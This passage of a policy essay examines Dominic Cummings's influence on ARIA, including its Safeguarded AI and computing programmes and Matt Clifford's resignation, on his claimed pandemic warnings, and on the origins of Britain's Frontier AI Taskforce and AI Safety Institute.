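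Cummings suggested four people of the sort he would involve, including Hsu and the mathematician Tim Gowers. The government chose none of them to lead ARIA. Its first chief executive was Ilan Gur, an American materials scientist turned entrepreneur who had helped set up ARPA-E, an American agency for energy research modelled on ARPA. Cummings had wanted somebody who knew both laboratories and start-ups, and Gur fits that description well. Cummings told the MPs that he should have no role in ARIA and would refuse one.

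ARIA's budget bothers Phillips more than it bothered Cummings, who thought freedom mattered much more than money. DARPA, as ARPA is now called, gets about $4 billion a year. Phillips worries that in ten years nobody will know whether ARIA failed because the idea was bad or because it funded too few projects. Cummings insisted that ARIA's money was always meant to be additional. When Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, pointed out that the March 2021 Budget had announced nothing extra for ARIA, Cummings admitted that he hadn't watched the Budget.

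ARIA differs most from Cummings's model in how long it funds research. He imagined finding the next Licklider and giving them £50 million a year for a decade. Allison Gardner, a Labour MP and former researcher, told Gur and Clifford in 2025 that their three-to-five-year programmes sounded like the short-term funding scientists already suffer from. Gur said a successful programme might lead to a second or third. Clifford answered that if nobody else wants to fund the work by then, ARIA has failed. Clifford's rule guards against continuing to fund failing work, but it might also have ended the research that led to the internet.

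### Was ARPA worth copying?

Terence Kealey, an emeritus professor of clinical biochemistry, thinks Cummings misread the history. He made the case in *No to ARPA* (2020), a paper for the free-market Adam Smith Institute. In a separate article, he rejects the economist Mariana Mazzucato's claim that DARPA was responsible for key advances in microchips and personal computing. He credits PARC, a private laboratory, and argues in the Spectator that the computing revolution happened because ARPA's budget was cut. In his view, good researchers are scarce, so a government that hires them to follow their own interests takes them away from companies that would use them better. He points to Harold Wilson's 1963 promise to transform Britain through science, which ended with the financial crisis of 1976.

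Kealey is right that ARPA did not build the personal computer alone. But Taylor had worked at ARPA before he went to PARC, and Xerox hired many people who had trained on ARPA grants, even if the cuts may have moved them to industry. The 1976 crisis had so many causes that it is weak evidence about research funding. The worry about scarce researchers also matters less for an agency this small, since Clark said about 98 per cent of public science funding would go through other bodies. Phillips adds that markets can start too late, citing mRNA vaccines, which DARPA supported long before anyone could sell one.

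James Wilsdon, a scholar of research policy, complained that the mythology around Cummings had stifled debate about the agency. Cummings's fame did make it easy to treat a question about research funding as a question about him. But the debate did take place. *Visions of ARPA* (Bonvillian, King and colleagues, 2020) set out competing designs while he was still in Number 10, and two of its contributors, David Willetts and Jo Johnson, had been science ministers.

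MPs complained that nobody could tell them what ARIA was for. Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative, asked Cummings whether the plan amounted to "boiling the ocean with 800 million quid". Labour wanted Parliament to give the agency a mission. Phillips replies that nobody founding ARPA after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 would have told it to create the personal computing industry. If ministers already knew the right mission, he says, they could give that mission to UKRI.

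That is a good argument against naming the invention in advance, but a weaker one against having a purpose. As Cummings himself told MPs, the original ARPA existed to save America from strategic surprise. He wanted ARIA to speed up discovery and win "strategic advantage" for Britain in some fields. Gur described ARIA's mission more loosely, as unlocking breakthroughs that can benefit everyone.

This vagueness makes it easier for ARIA to deny sole responsibility for keeping science companies in Britain than it would have been under Cummings's mission. In September 2026, after pressure from the House of Lords over ARIA's partnerships with American investors, Gur's successor Kathleen Fisher said that keeping them there was "not only Aria's responsibility", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026).

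### What has ARIA done for AI?

Cummings did not ask ARIA to work on AI. In 2021 he advised against putting "buzzwords like AI, quantum, net zero" in its mission, because he thought its staff should find the important problems themselves. He did think ARIA should be able to back the next DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had gone to California to raise money because British funders did not think about backing companies like his.

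ARIA's staff chose to fund AI research. The agency hires programme directors for three to five years, and each looks for a neglected opportunity, publishes a thesis for outsiders to criticise, and asks the chief executive for a budget. The board does not pick programmes.

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist known as davidad, used this freedom to start Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme. Suppose, for example, that an electricity company wants to use the programme's approach to run its grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and an exact statement of what must never happen, such as overloading a line. An AI then designs a controller and supplies a proof that, according to the model, the controller will never let this happen. A simpler program checks the proof, and the company uses the controller only if the proof is valid. The company doesn't have to trust the AI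 or understand how it works. However, the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and human society is much harder to model than a grid.

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the programme's machine learning, and it funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part as cancelled. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that progress in the last four or five leading AI models had convinced him that many of the abilities he needed would soon arrive anyway, and that he expected to reject every applicant. When he mentioned this close to the deadline, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

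ARIA was able to drop an £18 million plan without a long argument with Whitehall, which was the freedom Cummings had wanted. He told MPs it had taken him 18 months to get rid of a form on which pure mathematicians had to predict the impact of their work. However, ARIA's change of mind meant that the applicants lost the time they had spent applying. The computer-checked proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 suggest that Dalrymple was right about at least one of the abilities.

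Nora Ammann has since taken over from Dalrymple and published a second version of the programme's thesis. The core aim is still to build mathematical tools for checking AI, but ARIA has shifted the programme towards using them, probably first in cybersecurity and microelectronics.

ARIA gave £42 million to Scaling Compute, its main computing programme. The programme's director, Suraj Bramhavar, wants to cut the cost of AI hardware by a factor of a thousand by finding alternatives to today's chips. He was the first ARIA director to launch a programme. Within six months he had concluded that two of its projects were not what he had thought, and ARIA moved to shut them down. The programme began in 2024, so its main results are not due before 2027. A newer group of directors is exploring cryptographic methods that would let large numbers of AI agents deal with each other safely.

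### Results so far

By September 2025 ARIA had committed about £450 million across all its fields. The best examples Gur gave were promising but at an early stage. A non-profit start-up working on ultrasound for the brain had met a neurosurgeon through ARIA, and the agency was funding their clinical trial for patients with depression that drugs could not treat. A two-person company that makes autonomous ocean vessels had found investors after joining a climate programme. All eight of the first directors had produced a programme, although Clifford had feared that only four would.

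None of this is yet a breakthrough, and Gur and Clifford did not claim that it was. Cummings had said that perhaps two thirds of ARIA's projects ought to fail, because a lower rate would mean it was taking too few risks. Clifford said in 2025 that he expected real failures but that ARIA was not yet at the stage of moving money between whole programmes. It is too early to judge the agency by Cummings's standard or by the usual standard of success.

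### Clifford's move to Anthropic

Carol Monaghan, a Scottish National Party MP, asked Cummings in 2021 whether extreme freedom would lead to extreme cronyism. He answered that Leslie Groves had awarded atomic bomb contracts on a handshake, and that Congress had later found no corruption. Malthouse returned to the question in 2025, asking what would stop programme directors from joining organisations they had funded. Gur said directors could not fund anything in which they had a financial interest, but that ARIA was still writing its rules for directors who leave.

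The first big test came when Clifford, the chair, planned to join Anthropic. Officials learned of his plan on 31 July 2026, as McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told the Commons committee. They decided that he could keep both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company and did not use ARIA's information to help it. Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September, putting him in charge of relations with governments outside North America. Two days later, in her House of Commons letter about the Hugging Face attack, Onwurah also complained of "a clear conflict of interest".

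On 6 September, Clifford decided to resign as chair, saying he did not want his new job to become a distraction. Stan's *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) cites a Guardian report that senior MPs forced him out. Onwurah said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). McDonald let him stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, but banned any partnership between ARIA and Anthropic during that time and required ARIA to report fortnightly on how it was using the safeguards.

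There is no public evidence that Clifford steered money to Anthropic, and as chair he did not choose programmes. The harder problem was the information available to a chair, who still knows what he has read even if he recuses himself from a decision. ARIA receives unpublished ideas from researchers across the country, and an AI company could profit from many of them.

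## Did his view of the pandemic shape the Frontier AI Taskforce?

Before he went to Anthropic, Clifford also helped to design the Frontier AI Taskforce, the British government's AI safety research team. Rishi Sunak's government created it in 2023 with £100 million, modelled it on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Cummings had backed the Vaccine Taskforce and urged politicians to take AI seriously, and he met Sunak a few months before the announcement. But he is not known to have claimed publicly that he shaped the AI team, though he may have done so to subscribers of his newsletter, and no one on Sunak's side is known to have credited him.

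### Dangers that grow faster than governments act

Cummings does not seem to have made a full public comparison of pandemics and AI. The parallel comes from a theory of government he applies to both, that some dangers look small for a long time and then grow faster than officials can respond. If cases of a disease double every four days, they multiply 128-fold in four weeks, so a department that takes a month to approve a purchase will face a far bigger outbreak by the time it buys.

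He gave Patel an example from March 2020. Officials told him that protective equipment for the NHS would not arrive until the summer because it always came from China by ship. Hospitals would need it most in the next three to four weeks, so Cummings told the officials to send planes that day. He says only the prime minister could override the rules preventing this. In calmer times, the same habits cause years of delay. Officials told his team about a data project that had taken two and a half years. The work itself took eight to twelve weeks, and they spent the rest of the time emailing each other about legal permissions.

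In *Heart of Power*, Cummings (2025) traced the problem to the decades before the First World War, when Britain failed to create "institutions able to think through crises of modern speed and scale". He thinks setting priorities and carrying them out matter more as technology makes crises bigger.

Cummings says he organised a meeting on biosecurity in the summer of 2020, partly because he wondered whether Covid had leaked from a laboratory. Officials assured him that the things he was worried about were impossible or ten years away. He then turned to a young neuroscientist named James, presumably Phillips, whom the officials did not know. James said he had personally done nearly all of them in the lab in the previous two or three years. This is Cummings's own account of a closed meeting, and it reflects very well on him.

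Cummings told Patel that he had meant the OpenAI T-shirt to make people pay attention to AI, and that this had seemed "extremely eccentric". He also expected "repeats of the COVID experience", many of them worse. As an example, he said a financial crash worse than that of 2008 was "perfectly plausible" within two years, but no such crash happened.

Patel came closer than Cummings to stating the parallel between the pandemic and AI. He suggested that some clever people understand exponential growth but don't see how bad a pandemic could be, or understand power laws but don't see what happens when companies scale up AI. Cummings replied by comparing the temperaments of two mathematicians, John von Neumann and Kurt Gödel, and did not discuss the link.

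The pandemic analogy is useful on delay but a weaker guide to what to do. A health ministry can count infections and knows it wants fewer of them, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Viruses also spread on their own, whereas a small number of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a government can question those companies, test their products or regulate them before anything goes wrong.

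### Did he warn of Covid?

On 25 May 2020 Cummings held a press conference in the Downing Street garden to explain his trips during lockdown. He said he had warned about pandemics for years and had written in 2019 about "the possible threat of coronaviruses and the urgent need for planning".

The first claim is true. The Independent's *Coronavirus* reported that the PA news agency had found 15 uses of the word "pandemic" on his blog. The claim about coronaviruses is false.

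The post he meant dates from 4 March 2019 and is about accidents in high-security laboratories. Lowry (2020) copied part of it onto another blog, including Cummings's warning that researchers were about to resume experiments on viruses that could kill many millions of people, in laboratories that "clearly present an unacceptable risk of causing a disastrous pandemic". His evidence came from Lynn Klotz's article *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). Klotz was most worried about bird flu that scientists had altered to spread through the air between mammals. At least 14 laboratories, mostly in Asia, were doing this research, and Klotz found that human error caused most of the incidents that might expose their staff.

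The words "coronavirus" and "Sars" did not appear in Cummings's 2019 blog post until April 2020. Full Fact compared archived copies in *A 2019 Dominic Cummings blog post was recently edited to explicitly mention a coronavirus* and found that a passage had been added between 8 and 15 April. In *Dominic Cummings edited an old blog to add a reference to coronaviruses*, Manavis (2020) reports that the site's records put the edit at 20:55 on 14 April and that Downing Street confirmed it. Cummings returned to work in Number 10 on the same day as the edit.

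The new passage, another extract from Klotz's article, described an American defence laboratory that had accidentally sent live anthrax to almost 200 other laboratories over 12 years. It also described two researchers in China who caught SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus, from samples that still contained live virus. They infected several other people, one of whom died in 2004.

An unnamed Number 10 source argued that the original post had linked to the article, which did discuss coronaviruses. Cummings had therefore probably read about them, but he claimed to have written about the threat, and the text of the 2019 post did not mention coronaviruses. Even the edited version is about viruses escaping from laboratories, so it is a poor example of a call to plan for a coronavirus outbreak.

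The confusion persisted in May 2021, when Cummings gave evidence to MPs. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the chair told him that his blog had warned of "a real danger of a worldwide pandemic". Those words were Klotz's and referred to bird flu.

The original post was still a sensible warning, especially if Covid began with a laboratory accident, which remains in dispute. But Whitehall already knew that a pandemic was likely. In 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, and concluded that it could not quickly move extra resources to where they were needed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) reported that officials failed to act on many of the exercise's findings. It conceded that this partly vindicated Cummings's view that civil servants write reports and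 then nothing happens.

Cummings had been in Number 10 for half a year by the time Covid arrived. According to Health Policy Insight's summary of his May 2021 evidence, a procurement review was one of his priorities in January and February 2020. He wrote Johnson a note about Covid in February, but could not remember attending any of that month's five meetings of COBRA, the government's emergency committee. He had thought about pandemics more than most political advisers, but that did not make him much quicker to anticipate this one.

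### Data in Number 10

Cummings responded to Whitehall's weakness by bringing in outsiders. Ben Warner, a physicist and data scientist who had worked on the Vote Leave campaign, became a special adviser in December 2019 and began building a data office in Number 10. When Covid came, Cummings sent Warner to COBRA and to meetings of SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the government in emergencies. Cummings also brought in Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), an investigation by the campaign group The Citizens, reports that Hassabis attended a SAGE meeting.

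Warner had previously worked at Faculty, a London AI company that did data work for Vote Leave. His brother Marc runs Faculty. Cummings told Patel that one of the most useful people in the pandemic had a physics PhD, worked in AI, and had built a business that had worked with Whitehall. He did not name this person, but the description fits Marc Warner well.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, working with 1843 magazine, gave a much less flattering account a week after Cummings left office. It spoke to 17 contractors, former government employees and members of his team, who said he had wanted every department to send live data to Number 10 so that the prime minister could spot failures without relying on the Treasury. Covid gave him a reason to collect the data and the power to centralise it. On 12 March 2020 he met 22 technology companies, including Apple, Google and Amazon.

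The results were poor. The government relied on consultants to plan its testing system and run parts of it. That summer its contact tracers failed to reach 20 per cent of people who had tested positive. In October, Test and Trace temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases because it was using Excel spreadsheets, a risk somebody had pointed out to Downing Street months earlier. One former government adviser called Cummings "a bit of a fraud".

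The investigation is convincing about the results, but it blames Cummings for some things he did not control. He did not run Test and Trace, and previous governments had spent 20 years shrinking the public laboratories. The investigation also reported that Simon Stevens, the head of the NHS, had resisted sending detailed performance data to Number 10, which is the kind of obstruction Cummings complains about.

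Several technology leaders refused to help, some because they wanted no part in Brexit and others because they did not want to work for Cummings. This finding is more damaging because his theory of state capacity depends on attracting talented outsiders. The post of chief digital officer, first advertised in September 2019, was still empty when he left.

### Who thought of the Vaccine Taskforce?

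Cummings has given two accounts of how the vaccine taskforce began. In March 2021 he told MPs that the health ministry had been a "smoking ruin" on procurement. *An ARIA of revenge, sung by Dominic Cummings* (Cowper, 2021) reports him saying that Vallance came to Number 10 and proposed a separate taskforce. He said that he, the Cabinet Secretary and others agreed, and decided that it must have the prime minister's direct authority. Two years later Cummings told Patel, "I said, with others, in March 2020" that the normal system could not cope with vaccines, without mentioning Vallance.

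Both versions could be true, but the earlier one is the better guide to whose idea it was. Cummings gave it closer to the events, and he credited someone else when he could have claimed the idea himself. Cowper, who plainly dislikes him, wrote that Cummings had joined "a long queue" of people wanting to be associated with the success. Kate Bingham led the Vaccine Taskforce and its purchasing, and the NHS gave the injections with help from the Army and volunteers. Cummings probably contributed most by helping the new body get the prime minister's backing. That backing matters in Whitehall, though the evidence for his role in getting it comes mostly from him.

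Cummings thinks the Vaccine Taskforce worked because one person was in charge, with the authority to match, and because Johnson freed that person from the normal rules on procurement and hiring. Cummings took the idea of giving one person both responsibility and authority from Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project.

Cummings tried the same thing with rapid Covid testing and found that a promise of freedom was not enough. He put a former commander of the SAS, the British special forces regiment, in charge, and the officials responsible for hiring and procurement nodded in agreement at the Cabinet table. A week later the commander told him that nothing had changed. The officials gave way only after Cummings called them back and threatened to have the prime minister sack people. He says that after he left Number 10, Whitehall reimposed its rules on the Vaccine Taskforce and "basically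 closed" it.

### The AI version

The Frontier AI Taskforce began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Like the Vaccine Taskforce, it had its own money, a chair from outside the civil service and a mission from the prime minister. In its first progress report, it called itself "a start-up inside government" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). It said that a neutral body had to test advanced models, because otherwise AI companies would be assessing their own models. It also warned that AI which got better at modelling biology could make biological threats worse. This direct link between AI and pandemics is different from the one in Cummings's theory about slow governments.

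When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the science and technology department had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, his team had more than 30 technical researchers, according to a progress report by the AI Safety Institute. The report's account begins "First, we built state capacity". "State capacity" is a common academic term that many people in Westminster use, so the wording may not reflect Cummings's influence, even though it sounds like him.

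The comparison with vaccines is limited because the Vaccine Taskforce's progress was easier to measure. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, an essay on a later team, attributes much of the Vaccine Taskforce's success to its clear, measurable aims. It had to buy a certain number of vaccines, and there was a timetable for delivering the doses. Hogarth's team had to work out how to measure the danger from AI before it could tell whether its work was reducing that danger.

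On 2 November 2023, during Sunak's global summit on AI safety, the government turned the Taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as chair, according to its announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition to the UK AI Security Institute*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the change and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards defence and national security.

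Cummings told Patel that the system devours new bodies very quickly once the prime minister stops protecting them. The Institute has outlasted two prime ministers, and the third read its warning aloud to MPs. Whitehall can evidently keep a new technical body going when governments of both parties want it.

### The talks with Sunak

Cummings knew Sunak well. He had supported making him chancellor in 2020 because he thought Sunak was brighter and harder-working than most ministers and willing to run the Treasury jointly with Number 10. But during his 2022 campaign for the Conservative leadership, Sunak promised that Cummings would have "absolutely nothing to do with" his government.

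Cummings and Sunak met in December 2022, soon after Sunak became prime minister, and again over dinner in North Yorkshire in July 2023. Cummings says they did not speak in between. He told the Sunday Times in late 2023 that he had offered to help Sunak beat Labour if Number 10 prioritised the "most critical things". The London Economic lists these as nuclear weapons infrastructure, future pandemics, defence procurement, AI and "broken core Government institutions". In a fuller version published by Steerpike, the Spectator's gossip column, Cummings specifies "natural and engineered pandemics".

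Cummings says Sunak turned him down. He wrote that the prime minister wanted him to work secretly on politics and communication, and would let him deal with his priorities only after the election. Cummings says he declined, and he described the July conversation as "essentially a repeat".

Downing Street replied that the talks were a "private political discussion" that broadly covered politics and campaigning, and that nobody had offered Cummings a job, according to the BBC's *Sunak wanted me to secretly work on election strategy* (2023). It did not say whether AI had come up. The Liberal Democrats complained that Sunak had not declared the meetings, so there is no official record to check.

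### How could his ideas have reached the Taskforce?

The December meeting is the best evidence that Cummings gave direct advice. He says he raised AI there, and the government announced the Taskforce within about four months. The July dinner came too late to explain the Taskforce's creation. Minutes of the AI Council (2023) show that a minister was discussing the Taskforce with the government's outside advisers on AI by 26 April. Hogarth had started work by June.

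Cummings wanted AI to be a priority, but that doesn't mean he proposed a team of researchers to test models. He published his list a year after the meeting, when Sunak had already held his summit, and he says Sunak rejected his terms. In the Patel interview, given after the Taskforce had started work, he said politicians "aren't really interested" in finding out what China was doing with AI, and he described Sunak as a prime minister at the mercy of events. Cummings readily describes the terms he set for Johnson, so if he thought he had persuaded Sunak to create the Taskforce, he would probably have said so in that interview.

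Cummings's views could also have reached the Taskforce through his former colleagues. Minutes from June (AI Council, 2023) list Marc Warner, the head of Faculty, as a member of the council, which gave him regular access to ministers. His membership shows that he had a chance to influence AI policy, but not that he designed the Taskforce or was passing on Cummings's views. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence, but by then Hassabis ran Google DeepMind and did not need Cummings to introduce him to a prime minister.

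Clifford's position as chair of ARIA is weak evidence that Cummings influenced the Taskforce. Ministers appointed Clifford in 2022, well after Cummings had left Number 10, and the Taskforce was separate from ARIA. As a technology investor, Clifford had his own reasons to follow AI and his own contacts, including Hassabis, who according to The Citizens had a financial link to Clifford's company. Chairing ARIA may have made Clifford better known in Whitehall, in which case Cummings helped by accident. Showing more than that would require evidence that Cummings got him one of the jobs or discussed the Taskforce with him.

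Sunak's government had plenty of reasons to act on AI apart from Cummings. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, just before Cummings's first meeting with Sunak. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, links the Taskforce's launch to the attention AI received after that release. Clifford told a parliamentary committee that ChatGPT and the more powerful models on the way were the reason for the 2023 summit, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

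The AI companies also had direct access to Sunak, who met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023 (UK government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). The Taskforce had been announced a month earlier, so the meeting cannot have caused its creation, but it may have pushed the team further towards safety. Six days after the meeting, all three executives signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Citizens also found several followers of effective altruism in the Taskforce. That movement had worried about both engineered pandemics and AI for years, so the Taskforce did not need Cummings to suggest the comparison.

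ChatGPT prompted governments to act in 2023, and the United States announced its own AI safety institute that November. But the Vaccine Taskforce explains why Britain chose a small team with an outside chair and a start-up's habits. Cummings's most plausible influence was on this structure, although it was second-hand. The Vaccine Taskforce was Vallance's idea, by Cummings's own account. Bingham's success made it worth copying, and Sunak had seen the model for himself as chancellor.

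Governments have continued to copy the vaccine model without Cummings. Burnham's government has created a separate AI Taskforce meant to direct its whole AI strategy, and British Progress reports that it too will follow that model. Patrick Vallance chairs it, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.
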